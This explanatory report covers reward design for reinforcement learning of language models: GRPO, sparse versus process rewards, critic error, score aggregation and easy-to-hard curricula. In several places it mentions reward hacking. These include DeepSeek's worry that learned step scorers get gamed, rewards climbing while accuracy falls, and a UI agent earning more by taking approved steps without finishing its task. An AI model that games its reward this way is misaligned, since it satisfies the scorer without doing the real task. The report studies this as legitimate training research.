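# Staged and layered rewards for training language models to reason

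## Rewards, granularity and stability in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions behind high scores more likely. It has become a standard late stage in training language models, above all for mathematics and programming, where a computer program can check the final answer. Rewarding only correct answers is simple and hard to cheat, but it doesn't show where a long failed solution went wrong. Rewarding the steps as well gives more detailed feedback, but it can destabilize training or teach the model to satisfy the scorer instead of solving the problem. Staged and layered rewards are meant to ease this tradeoff. A staged reward changes during training. It might reward sensible first steps early on and only correct answers later. A layered reward keeps a single formula but divides it into levels, and points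 on a higher level count only once the model has met the level below.

### A language model as an agent

In the textbook account of reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto a language model. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy is the model itself, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The new state is the old text with the chosen token added, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choices. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, from prompt to final answer.

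The return from step t is the sum of the rewards still to come, R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Nearly everyone who trains language models sets γ to 1. If the only reward comes at the end of the rollout, the return is then the same from every token, so the first word of a solution gets as much credit as the line that determined the answer.

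The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase the expected return. To estimate it, the trainer samples rollouts, computes for each token the parameter change that would make that token more likely, multiplies the change by the return that followed, and averages the results. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this type, does little more than this. Its estimate is correct on average but varies widely between samples, because a rollout that succeeds by luck makes every token in it more likely, including the mistakes.

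A common way to reduce this noise is to measure how much better an action is than expected. The advantage of action a in state s is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking that action and V is the expected return from that state before the action is chosen. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to estimate V and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves at once.

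### GRPO, and groups that produce no update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model writes a group of G rollouts, a checker or a reward model scores them, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

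where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Suppose eight rollouts include two correct ones, with reward 1 for correct and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When the only reward comes at the end, all tokens of a rollout share its advantage.

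If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all eight are right, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group.

How often this happens follows from a short calculation. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then all G independent rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A binary reward is therefore informative with probability

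1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. This hardly matters for easy problems, but it is the main difficulty with sparse rewards on hard ones, because the problems the model could learn the most from are the ones that most often yield no update. Larger groups help but require proportionally more generated text, and no group size helps when p is zero.

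Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often groups are unanimous, meaning that the answers sampled for a problem are all right or all wrong. They used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. With groups of G = 8 answers, about 44% of the problems would give a unanimous group. At G = 64 the figure is still 17%, and for 11.2% of the problems the 64 recorded attempts were all right or all wrong. These figures will differ for other models and collections, and they shift as a model improves.

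The same authors proved that when k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update for that problem equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average correct direction and the average incorrect one. That multiplier is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.5 for an even split of eight, 0.33 when only one rollout succeeds, and zero for a unanimous group. (The division in the formula also gives lopsided groups extra weight, which matters for layered rewards.)

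A direct response is to discard unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results, so the batch doesn't shrink as the model masters more problems. This doesn't help with problems the model never solves, which drop out of training.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and two meanings of "dense"

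An outcome reward scores the whole rollout once, at the end. A process reward scores steps or tokens along the way. The scorer can be a fixed rule, such as a comparison with the known answer, or a reward model, a network trained to predict a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that a step score can measure either whether the step is correct on its own or how likely the solution is to succeed from there. For example, an accurate restatement of the problem would score well on correctness but barely change the odds of success.

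*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses process rewards. A reward model scores every step of every rollout in the group, the trainer normalises all these scores together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If a three-step solution has normalised scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. The last step gets the largest penalty, whereas an outcome reward would give tokens in all three steps the same advantage.

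People often call such rewards "dense", in contrast to a "sparse" reward for the final answer. This causes confusion because papers use "dense" for two different properties.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a dense reward as one that gives different credit to different steps. Their main example cuts each solution at five points and samples several continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates how promising the solution was at that point. Each segment's reward is the change in this estimate from its start to its end, so a segment containing a fatal mistake gets a negative score even if everything before it was fine.

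*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses "dense reward" in a different sense, to mean one graded score for a whole output. The study trained a small model to rewrite search queries, and the score combined the quality of the retrieved documents with a rubric drawn from expert judgments. All tokens of a rewrite still share one advantage, but eight failed rewrites can now receive different scores. In the experiment, 44% of groups had some spread in reward, compared with 6.5% under a binary reward. This is one modest study of a task where partial success is easy to grade, and it may well be harder to grade in mathematics.

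Graded scores therefore help with unanimous groups, and scoring a rollout at more points helps identify which steps deserve credit. Step scores can also produce updates in unanimous groups if they vary. With the continuation method, they don't vary when the model also fails from every cut, because every estimate is then zero.

Scoring each token does not guarantee different credit for each token. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned reward that is dense in the sense that it can score every token, but the training procedure averages those scores over the rollout and gives all its tokens the same advantage. For any result about dense rewards, it is worth checking where the scores fall, how many values they can take, and what the algorithm does with them before the update.

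### What "unstable" can mean

Optimisation is stable when the model improves steadily at the real task. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) classifies instability by whether the update rule, the data, the parameters or the learning signal is disturbed. Errors in reward shaping disturb the learning signal. Papers on reward design more often start from a symptom, and they use "unstable" to describe at least four different symptoms.

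One problem is noise in the gradient. *DAPO* explains that unanimous groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, add to this noise because they contribute nothing to the update, which then rests on fewer problems and varies more by chance. In extreme cases, the gradient itself becomes very large. *R³L* (2026) reports a GRPO run on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, in which the size of the gradient spiked above 400 around step 190, just as performance began to collapse. The spike alone does not show whether it started the collapse or merely accompanied it.

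The reward can also change while the policy is learning. When the reward model is a neural network, developers may retrain it because the policy's solutions come to differ from those the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* does this and includes 10% older data in each retraining to prevent forgetting. The method for learning rewards from expert demonstrations alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. In both cases, an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. A reward schedule causes such changes deliberately, and they need not do harm. Two rounds of the *DeepSeekMath* procedure improved results, with the larger gain in the first.

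Training can also reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. Entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j summed over the vocabulary, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It falls to zero when one token has all the probability, and a steep drop during training is called entropy collapse. *DAPO* reports that rollouts for some problems then became nearly identical, which is a particular problem under GRPO because near-identical rollouts tend to earn equal rewards. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training reinforces. Without a correction, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose quickly, then levelled off below what the same model reached when its entropy was kept up.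 But entropy was a poor guide to performance on most of their benchmarks, so low entropy is only a warning sign.

Rising entropy can also be a problem. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward crashed, and found a sharp rise in entropy each time. In all four pairings of model and dataset, training stayed stable when they removed the token updates they predicted would raise entropy. When they also removed updates predicted to lower it strongly, the crash came sooner. They deliberately chose settings prone to collapse, so their result does not contradict the work on falling entropy, but it does mean that "keep entropy high" is too simple a rule.

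The symptom most specific to detailed rewards is a reward that rises while accuracy does not. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book about training on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This can happen when a failed attempt earns more than a successful one. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes training an agent to operate iPhone apps, with 1 point for each step a judge approves, up to 30 steps, and 10 for completing the task. Under this scheme, an agent that takes 25 approved steps without finishing the task earns 25 points, while one that finishes in eight steps earns at most 18.

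When Singh and colleagues gave their step reward a heavy weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the reward's update still pointed almost exactly in the direction that should improve accuracy, according to an independent estimate. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58 in the same run. They regard this result as consistent with over-optimising the reward, which seems right.

### Shaping and curricula

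Rewarding partial progress is older than machine learning. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot by first giving food for a slight turn towards it, then only for moving closer, and finally only when the beak touched it. He called this method shaping, which is usually defined as reinforcing successive approximations to a target behaviour. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, the word first appeared in his article "How to Teach Animals", though descriptions of the procedure came earlier.

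An important part of the method is that the trainer stops rewarding the earlier approximations. A pigeon that still got enough food for half-turns would have no reason to peck. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping now usually means adding an auxiliary reward to the task's own, whether or not it is ever removed. Skinner's procedure is closer to what this report calls a reward schedule. The procedure could also fail. His students Marian and Keller Breland tried to train a pig and a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for food. The pig began rooting the coin into the ground. The raccoon managed one coin but could not learn the task when the reward required two.

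Curriculum learning changes the training problems while keeping the reward fixed. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the idea in machine learning in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), citing animal shaping as a precedent. They trained networks on easier examples first and widened the range over time, for instance from regular geometric shapes to more varied ones. They argued that the easy examples present a smoother version of the problem, whose solution is a good starting point for the full one. For GRPO, the success-rate formula gives a more mechanical reason, since a problem is useful for training when the model solves it some of the time but not always.

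Researchers have tried four ways to get more signal without losing stability. They can keep the reward sparse and order the problems so that the model meets each one when some of its rollouts will succeed and others fail. They can use a dense reward but constrain its form. For example, deriving the reward from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, leaves the best policy unchanged. They can change the reward over time, as Skinner did with the pigeons. Or they can layer the reward, so that a rollout earns points for good style or efficient reasoning only if it meets a more basic requirement, such as a correct answer.

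## What finer rewards gain and what they cost

The case for all four approaches rests on the assumption that finer rewards carry more information but make training less stable. The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Claudio Fanconi, Nicolás Astorga and Mihaela van der Schaar trained the same models with a learned reward at three granularities. The coarsest reward usually gave the highest accuracy, and in one case accuracy with the finest was less than half as high. In other experiments, finer rewards produced large gains. The tradeoff between information and stability therefore seems real in some settings, but it probably depends less on the number of scores than on how accurate they are and how the algorithm combines them.

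### A learned reward at three granularities

Fanconi and colleagues designed Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL) to train a model from worked solutions alone, without a program to check its answers. The method infers a reward from those solutions. A second network, the critic, estimates the probability D that each token belongs to a good solution. The token's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below.

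The critic learns from a set of good solutions and a set of bad ones. The good set contains the expert solutions, plus any model solution that reaches the expert's answer. The bad set contains the model's other solutions, plus expert solutions with errors inserted, such as a flipped arithmetic sign. Because the model's writing appears in both sets, the critic can't succeed just by recognising the expert's style.

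The critic learns to score only the last token in one version, every fifteenth token in another, and every token in the third. A token without a score takes the score of the next token that has one. The critic trains alone for 250 steps, then gets three updates for every update to the policy.

The table gives the percentage of test questions each trained model answered correctly. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MMLU-Pro of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and MedReason of medical exam questions. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, trains the model to imitate the expert solutions directly. The last column gives the results of training with an ordinary outcome reward when an answer checker is available.

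| Dataset and model | Last token | Every 15 tokens | Every token | Supervised fine-tuning | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 70.1 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
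| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 71.8 |

According to the paper, the last-token reward was the best of the three in seven of the nine pairs. In the figures above, which come from its full results, it was best in six, because the every-token reward is half a point ahead for Qwen2.5-7B on MedReason. This discrepancy hardly matters, since all the MedReason gaps between granularities are smaller than the margins of error. The large losses from finer rewards were on GSM8K, for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, while Qwen3-4B never lost more than 2.6 points. The margins of error come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ, and the 38.4% might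 be partly bad luck.

The paper attributes the instability mainly to errors by the critic. Every token the critic trains on gets the label of the whole solution, so the correct opening lines of a failed attempt are labeled as bad. Scoring every token multiplies these errors and makes the policy's reward noisier. The critic also changes as the policy changes, so the reward for the same output keeps shifting. To limit these problems, the researchers clipped extreme rewards and trained the critic on older solutions as well as new ones. The learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, more often with denser scoring.

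The finer critics were better suited to finding mistakes. The test solutions were correct GSM8K solutions with one number or operator changed in each, and the sharpest drop in reward was used to locate the error. With the critic that scores every 15 tokens, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in up to 86.1% of cases, against 56% by chance. The best every-token critic reached 80.6%, but was more informative because chance was only 33%. Both critics had seen the same kinds of error in training, so the test was fairly easy.

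The critic can locate errors, but R-AIRL doesn't use this in training because it averages the token rewards into one advantage per rollout. The experiment therefore compares three ways of grading a whole solution. It does not test whether a model learns better when the algorithm credits or penalises individual tokens.

### Finer rewards that raised accuracy

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, got the opposite result with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Their process reward did not need a critic, because GSM8K comes with reference solutions and a program could compare each calculation in a rollout with the expected ones. The reward P was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They mixed it with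 an outcome reward O as λP + (1 − λ)O and trained with GRPO.

| Weight on steps (λ) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |

Accuracy rose with the weight on steps, except that a weight of 0.1 did worse than no weight. The paper suggests that the two signals conflicted. Even a small weight can have a large effect because GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation within each group. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the outcome reward O is the same for all rollouts. The differences in reward then come only from the step reward P, and both they and their standard deviation scale with λ, so λ cancels. A weight of 0.1 therefore has the same effect on those groups as a weight of 1, while in mixed groups the final answer has the most influence. This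 combination could explain the lower accuracy, but with only one training run per condition, a gap of 4.45 points could also be chance.

Reasoning quality did not rise with accuracy. On a small sample of 45 questions, the process-only model scored lowest on trace validity, which measures whether a solution is free of contradictions and unsupported jumps. It scored 0.22, compared with 0.40 for outcome-only training and 0.60 for the 0.9 mix. Its solutions also differed most from the reference length. The low validity is not very surprising, because a reward for matching numbers doesn't check that one step follows from another. According to the paper's abstract, process-only training gave higher step validity, but the results table shows the reverse.

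The gain in accuracy may come from unanimous groups, where a graded score can still favour the attempt that got the most steps right. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by asking whether a graded reward can teach a model something it almost never does on its own.

In one task, the model had to produce a particular line from a film. The sparse reward gave credit only for the exact line, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward measured closeness to the line by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.48% to 10.0% with the sparse reward and to 48.8% with the dense one.

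The other task, a single problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. A larger language model checked each rollout for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to noticing that two families of solutions share the point (0, 0). The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the larger rewards for later ones made stopping early less attractive. A correct answer earned 1, and rollouts lost points for going in circles or failing to present an answer in the required format.

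Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% after training with the dense one. This is strong evidence that partial credit can help a model find a solution it rarely samples. Still, it is surprising that the sparse run stalled, because the formula in the previous section implies that at a 3.9% success rate, about 27% of groups of eight would include a success.

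The dense reward did not help models that never succeeded before training. Qwen3-8B did not produce the film line once in 10,000 attempts before training, and it still never did after training with either reward. The researchers also made a version of the AIME model that never gave the right answer, by fine-tuning it against that answer. Under the dense reward, this model's average score rose to about 0.6, the maximum without a correct answer, so it had apparently learned everything the partial credit covered, but its accuracy stayed at 0%.

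The authors conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours that are vanishingly unlikely in the original model. But the unmodified models that learned well from it started with success rates between about 0.5% and 4%, which supports a weaker claim about rare behaviours. People who knew the solution to one AIME problem wrote the AIME reward for that problem, and the test used the same problem. It would be much harder to write such a reward for thousands of problems, or to show that the skill carries over to new ones.

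In all three studies, each rollout ended up with one overall score. R-AIRL's scores, which came from a critic that was still learning, often hurt performance. The other two studies based their scores on reference solutions or hand-written milestones, and those scores mostly helped. This suggests that the source of the scores matters more than their number, but the studies also differ in models, tasks and algorithms, so a more controlled comparison is needed to confirm it.

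### Density itself

If density alone caused instability, finer scores should do harm even when they are right on average. The continuation method provides such scores, because it values each point in a solution by how often the model succeeds from there. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Segment Policy Optimization* to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with segments of different lengths. They measured length in "cutpoints", tokens the model had given a low probability, where the solution could easily have gone another way. Segments with two cutpoints worked slightly better than segments with five, and segments with a hundred did much worse.

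This is the reverse of the R-AIRL pattern, and here the algorithm did give each segment its own advantage. With five cutpoints per segment, accuracy was 56.7%, against 45.7% for GRPO. Part of this gap comes from the method's restriction of updates to low-probability tokens. GRPO with the same restriction reached 53.6%, which leaves a lead of about three points.

Singh and colleagues found similar results in 1,668 training runs, where the main drawback was the extra computation. After the same number of updates, their dense continuation reward was 1.5 points ahead of outcome-only GRPO, but the continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. With the same number of generated tokens, the continuation reward allowed 50 updates and the outcome reward 584, and the continuation reward finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time it was 7.8 points behind. Guo and colleagues reported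 a lead at equal clock time, so the drawback depends on the setup. Neither study suggests that fine-grained scores are destabilising in themselves.

### Errors in the scorer

The best test of scorer error holds density fixed and changes only the critic. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B and PPO. An ordinary critic predicts the chance of success from the problem and the solution so far. The improved critic also uses other attempts at the same problem, labeled correct or incorrect. When checked against real continuations, its prediction error was less than half the ordinary critic's in every part of the solution. In the middle, where prediction is hardest, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

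In PPO, λ (unrelated to the mixing weight above) controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic. With λ close to 1, a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the critic's prediction. With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in prediction from one token to the next, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), so all the credit comes from the critic. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
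|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| Sees other attempts | 16.56% | 29.27% |

Token-level credit hurt performance with the ordinary critic and helped greatly with the better one. GRPO reached 18.96%, between the two. The comparison with GRPO is not quite fair, because the critics had learned from a large collection of earlier rollouts. Comparing the two critics with each other is fair, but the experiment covered only one small model and a short round of training. The critics also stayed fixed during that round, so the experiment did not test critics that change during training.

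Finer credit requires a more accurate scorer. Suppose each prediction of the chance of success is off by about 0.1. Over a whole solution, the changes in prediction add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the errors in between cancel. But a typical token changes the chance of success by far less than 0.1, so its individual score is mostly error. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. When the agent's training switched from one advantage per response to one per token, with the same rewards and critic training, average success fell from 54.4% to 50.1%. Success on coding tasks fell from 26.6% to 18.8%, although one of the four task types improved slightly.

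The kind of error also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty answer checkers, found that random errors mostly just slow learning. In one of those studies, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic errors in the checker for arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting some wrong ones could stall training or destroy performance. These results concern outcome rewards, but they probably apply to step scores too, since a critic that scores every token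 gives the policy more places to find errors it can exploit.

R-AIRL offers some support for this explanation. In a side experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 56% when the researchers sorted the critic's training examples by agreement with the expert's answer, and 31% when they did not. Scores came every 15 tokens in both cases, and only the critic's training differed.

However, after the run that ended at 38.4%, the every-token critic still scored a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, against 70% for the last-token critic. Using the every-token critic to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. The errors of a critic this useful should not have been enough to ruin the policy, unless the critic was much worse earlier in training. Unlike training, though, this reranking gave more weight to tokens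 near the end of a solution.

### How the scores are combined

That difference points to the way the algorithm combines the scores. Suppose a correct solution has three steps, each with a score of 0.9, and a wrong one has five steps at 0.9 followed by a final step at 0.1. The scorer has caught the mistake perfectly. What the model learns still depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
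|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lowest step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Sum | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Under the sum, the wrong solution scores higher because it is longer, and *Stop Summation* (2025) traces training collapses to sums of this kind. The average still ranks the two correctly, but by a small margin. R-AIRL averages over a few hundred tokens, most of which come before any mistake and are weak evidence of whether the answer will be right. Differences in style across those tokens could easily outweigh the few tokens that matter. The last-token version avoids this problem because its only score comes after the critic has seen the whole solution. This might explain much of the gap between 85.8% and 38.4%, although the authors did not test it.

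Rules that give each step its own credit have other weaknesses. *PRPO* (2026) sketches a mathematical argument that a process-only reward can teach a model to stop early, because the updates can keep lowering the probability that a solution reaches a late position. Results also depend on the weight given to the step scores. With weights between 0.25 and 1, the continuation reward of Singh and colleagues performed about the same as an outcome reward. With a weight of 5, the same kind of scores at the same density lowered performance by 12.4 points.

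Scorer error therefore has the best experimental support of the three causes, and the rule for combining scores can determine how much damage the errors do. Density has little support as a cause on its own, but more scores create more chances for error and make the combining rule matter more.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could run a simple test with R-AIRL by training the every-token critic as before but rewarding the policy only with the critic's score for the last token. If accuracy on GSM8K returned to around 85%, the averaging was the main cause of the drop. If it stayed near 38%, the cause would be the critic or the way it changes during training. Repeating the run with a frozen critic would help distinguish the two.

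A fuller experiment would vary density, scorer error and the combining rule independently. It could start with step values estimated from many continuations, which are close to the truth, and apply them once per rollout, every 15 tokens or every token. It would then add errors of a known size, either random or tied to something the model can control, such as its use of a particular phrase. Each version would be tested with several combining rules, including one that gives each segment its own advantage, and repeated enough times to measure chance variation. If density is harmful in itself, the model's accuracy should fall as scores become finer, even without added errors. If scorer error is the cause, the fall should appear only with added errors and be worst for those the model can exploit. If the combining rule is the cause, changing it should remove the fall even when the scores stay the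 same. Manvi and colleagues have run a small part of this design, with two critics and two settings of λ.

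## Keeping the reward sparse and ordering the problems

If errors in the scorer are the main danger of finer rewards, one remedy is to avoid learned scorers and check only the final answer. A task curriculum does this and changes the problems instead. It gives the model easier problems, or hard ones with the first steps filled in, which the model can sometimes solve, so it isn't left without updates. The reward still measures exactly what the developers want, so they never have to withdraw it the way Skinner withdrew food for half-turns.

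### DeepSeek's decision against process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Training with GRPO and 16 rollouts per problem raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The team gave three reasons for not using process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label steps at scale. Third, the team wrote that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process. The last two reasons concern errors in the scorer, which also caused harm in the experiments with different critics.

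The team did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search. They described their attempts to use these models in training in a single paragraph without accuracy figures, and warned that their failures do not prove the approach can't work. Their conclusion is therefore an experienced team's judgment, not the result of a controlled comparison. They used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. But they limited rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

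Their experience also shows that a sparse reward needs a capable starting model. Early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

DeepSeek may since have become more willing to use learned scorers for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026), which presents a theory of nested rewards, cites the company's 2026 work as an example of training in which a verifier or generative reward model scores the entire solution. Each rollout still gets only one score, so this is not a process reward.

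### Moving from easy problems to hard ones

The simplest curriculum trains the model on easy problems and switches to hard ones after a fixed number of steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more gradual version called E2H Reasoner, which sorts the training problems into trivial, easy, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, the level depends on the length of the plan. In Countdown, where it combines given numbers to reach a target, the level depends on the number of operations. MATH, a collection of competition problems, already has difficulty labels. GSM8K and AQuA, two sets of word problems, don't, so the researchers sampled 20 answers per question from the untrained model and divided the questions into quarters by error rate.

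E2H draws each training problem at random, with probabilities that shift towards the harder levels. Suppose the levels are numbered k = 0 to K − 1 and training lasts T steps. At step t, the cosine scheduler gives level k the weight

α_t(K − 1 − k) + (1 − α_t)k, where α_t = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

With four levels, the weights start at 3, 2, 1 and 0, become equal halfway through and end at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The Gaussian scheduler moves a point x_t along the scale of difficulty and favours the levels near it:

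exp(−(x_t − k)² / 2σ²), where x_t = (t/T)^β (K − 1)

In the Gaussian scheduler, a small σ concentrates training on one level at a time, and a β below 1 moves training past the easy levels quickly. A quarter of the way through training, the Gaussian scheduler with β and σ both at 0.5 draws about 1% of its problems from the trivial level, while the cosine scheduler still draws 43%.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems the Qwen model solved.

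| Training problems | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard level only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Equal mix of all levels | 21.1 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level after another | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine scheduler | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian scheduler, best of three settings | 32.9 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian scheduler, worst of three settings | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

The model needed easy problems to start learning. After training only on hard Blocksworld problems, it solved none at any level. But too many easy problems also did harm. With the cosine scheduler, the model solved every trivial and easy Blocksworld problem, 15.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns short, simple answers that work on trivial problems and never learns the reasoning that harder ones require. They therefore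 phase out the easy problems early when hard ones rarely earn a reward.

The best Gaussian results lead in all three columns, but the researchers chose them from three settings, none of which was best in every column. The setting that scored 32.9% on Blocksworld scored only 18.9% on Countdown, and the one that scored 41.0% on Countdown scored 10.5% on Blocksworld, half the score of an equal mix. On MATH, all the schedules that included easier problems scored within 2.4 points of each other. The untrained model could already solve 17.6% of the hard MATH problems but almost none of those in Countdown and Blocksworld, so ordering probably matters most when hard problems would otherwise produce no updates.

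The Llama results were similarly mixed. On hard problems, the Gaussian scheduler beat the equal mix on Blocksworld (44.1% to 38.9%) and MATH (32.3% to 22.0%) but fell slightly behind on Countdown (46.5% to 47.9%).

The researchers also derived a condition under which a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training. In their example with three levels, each easier level needs about half as many samples as the next, so the two easier levels add 77% to the samples needed for the hardest. The curriculum then uses fewer samples overall if learning the hardest level directly takes more than 1.77 times as many as learning it after the others. The theorem takes this ratio as given, so it doesn't show that learning easier problems first saves that many samples.

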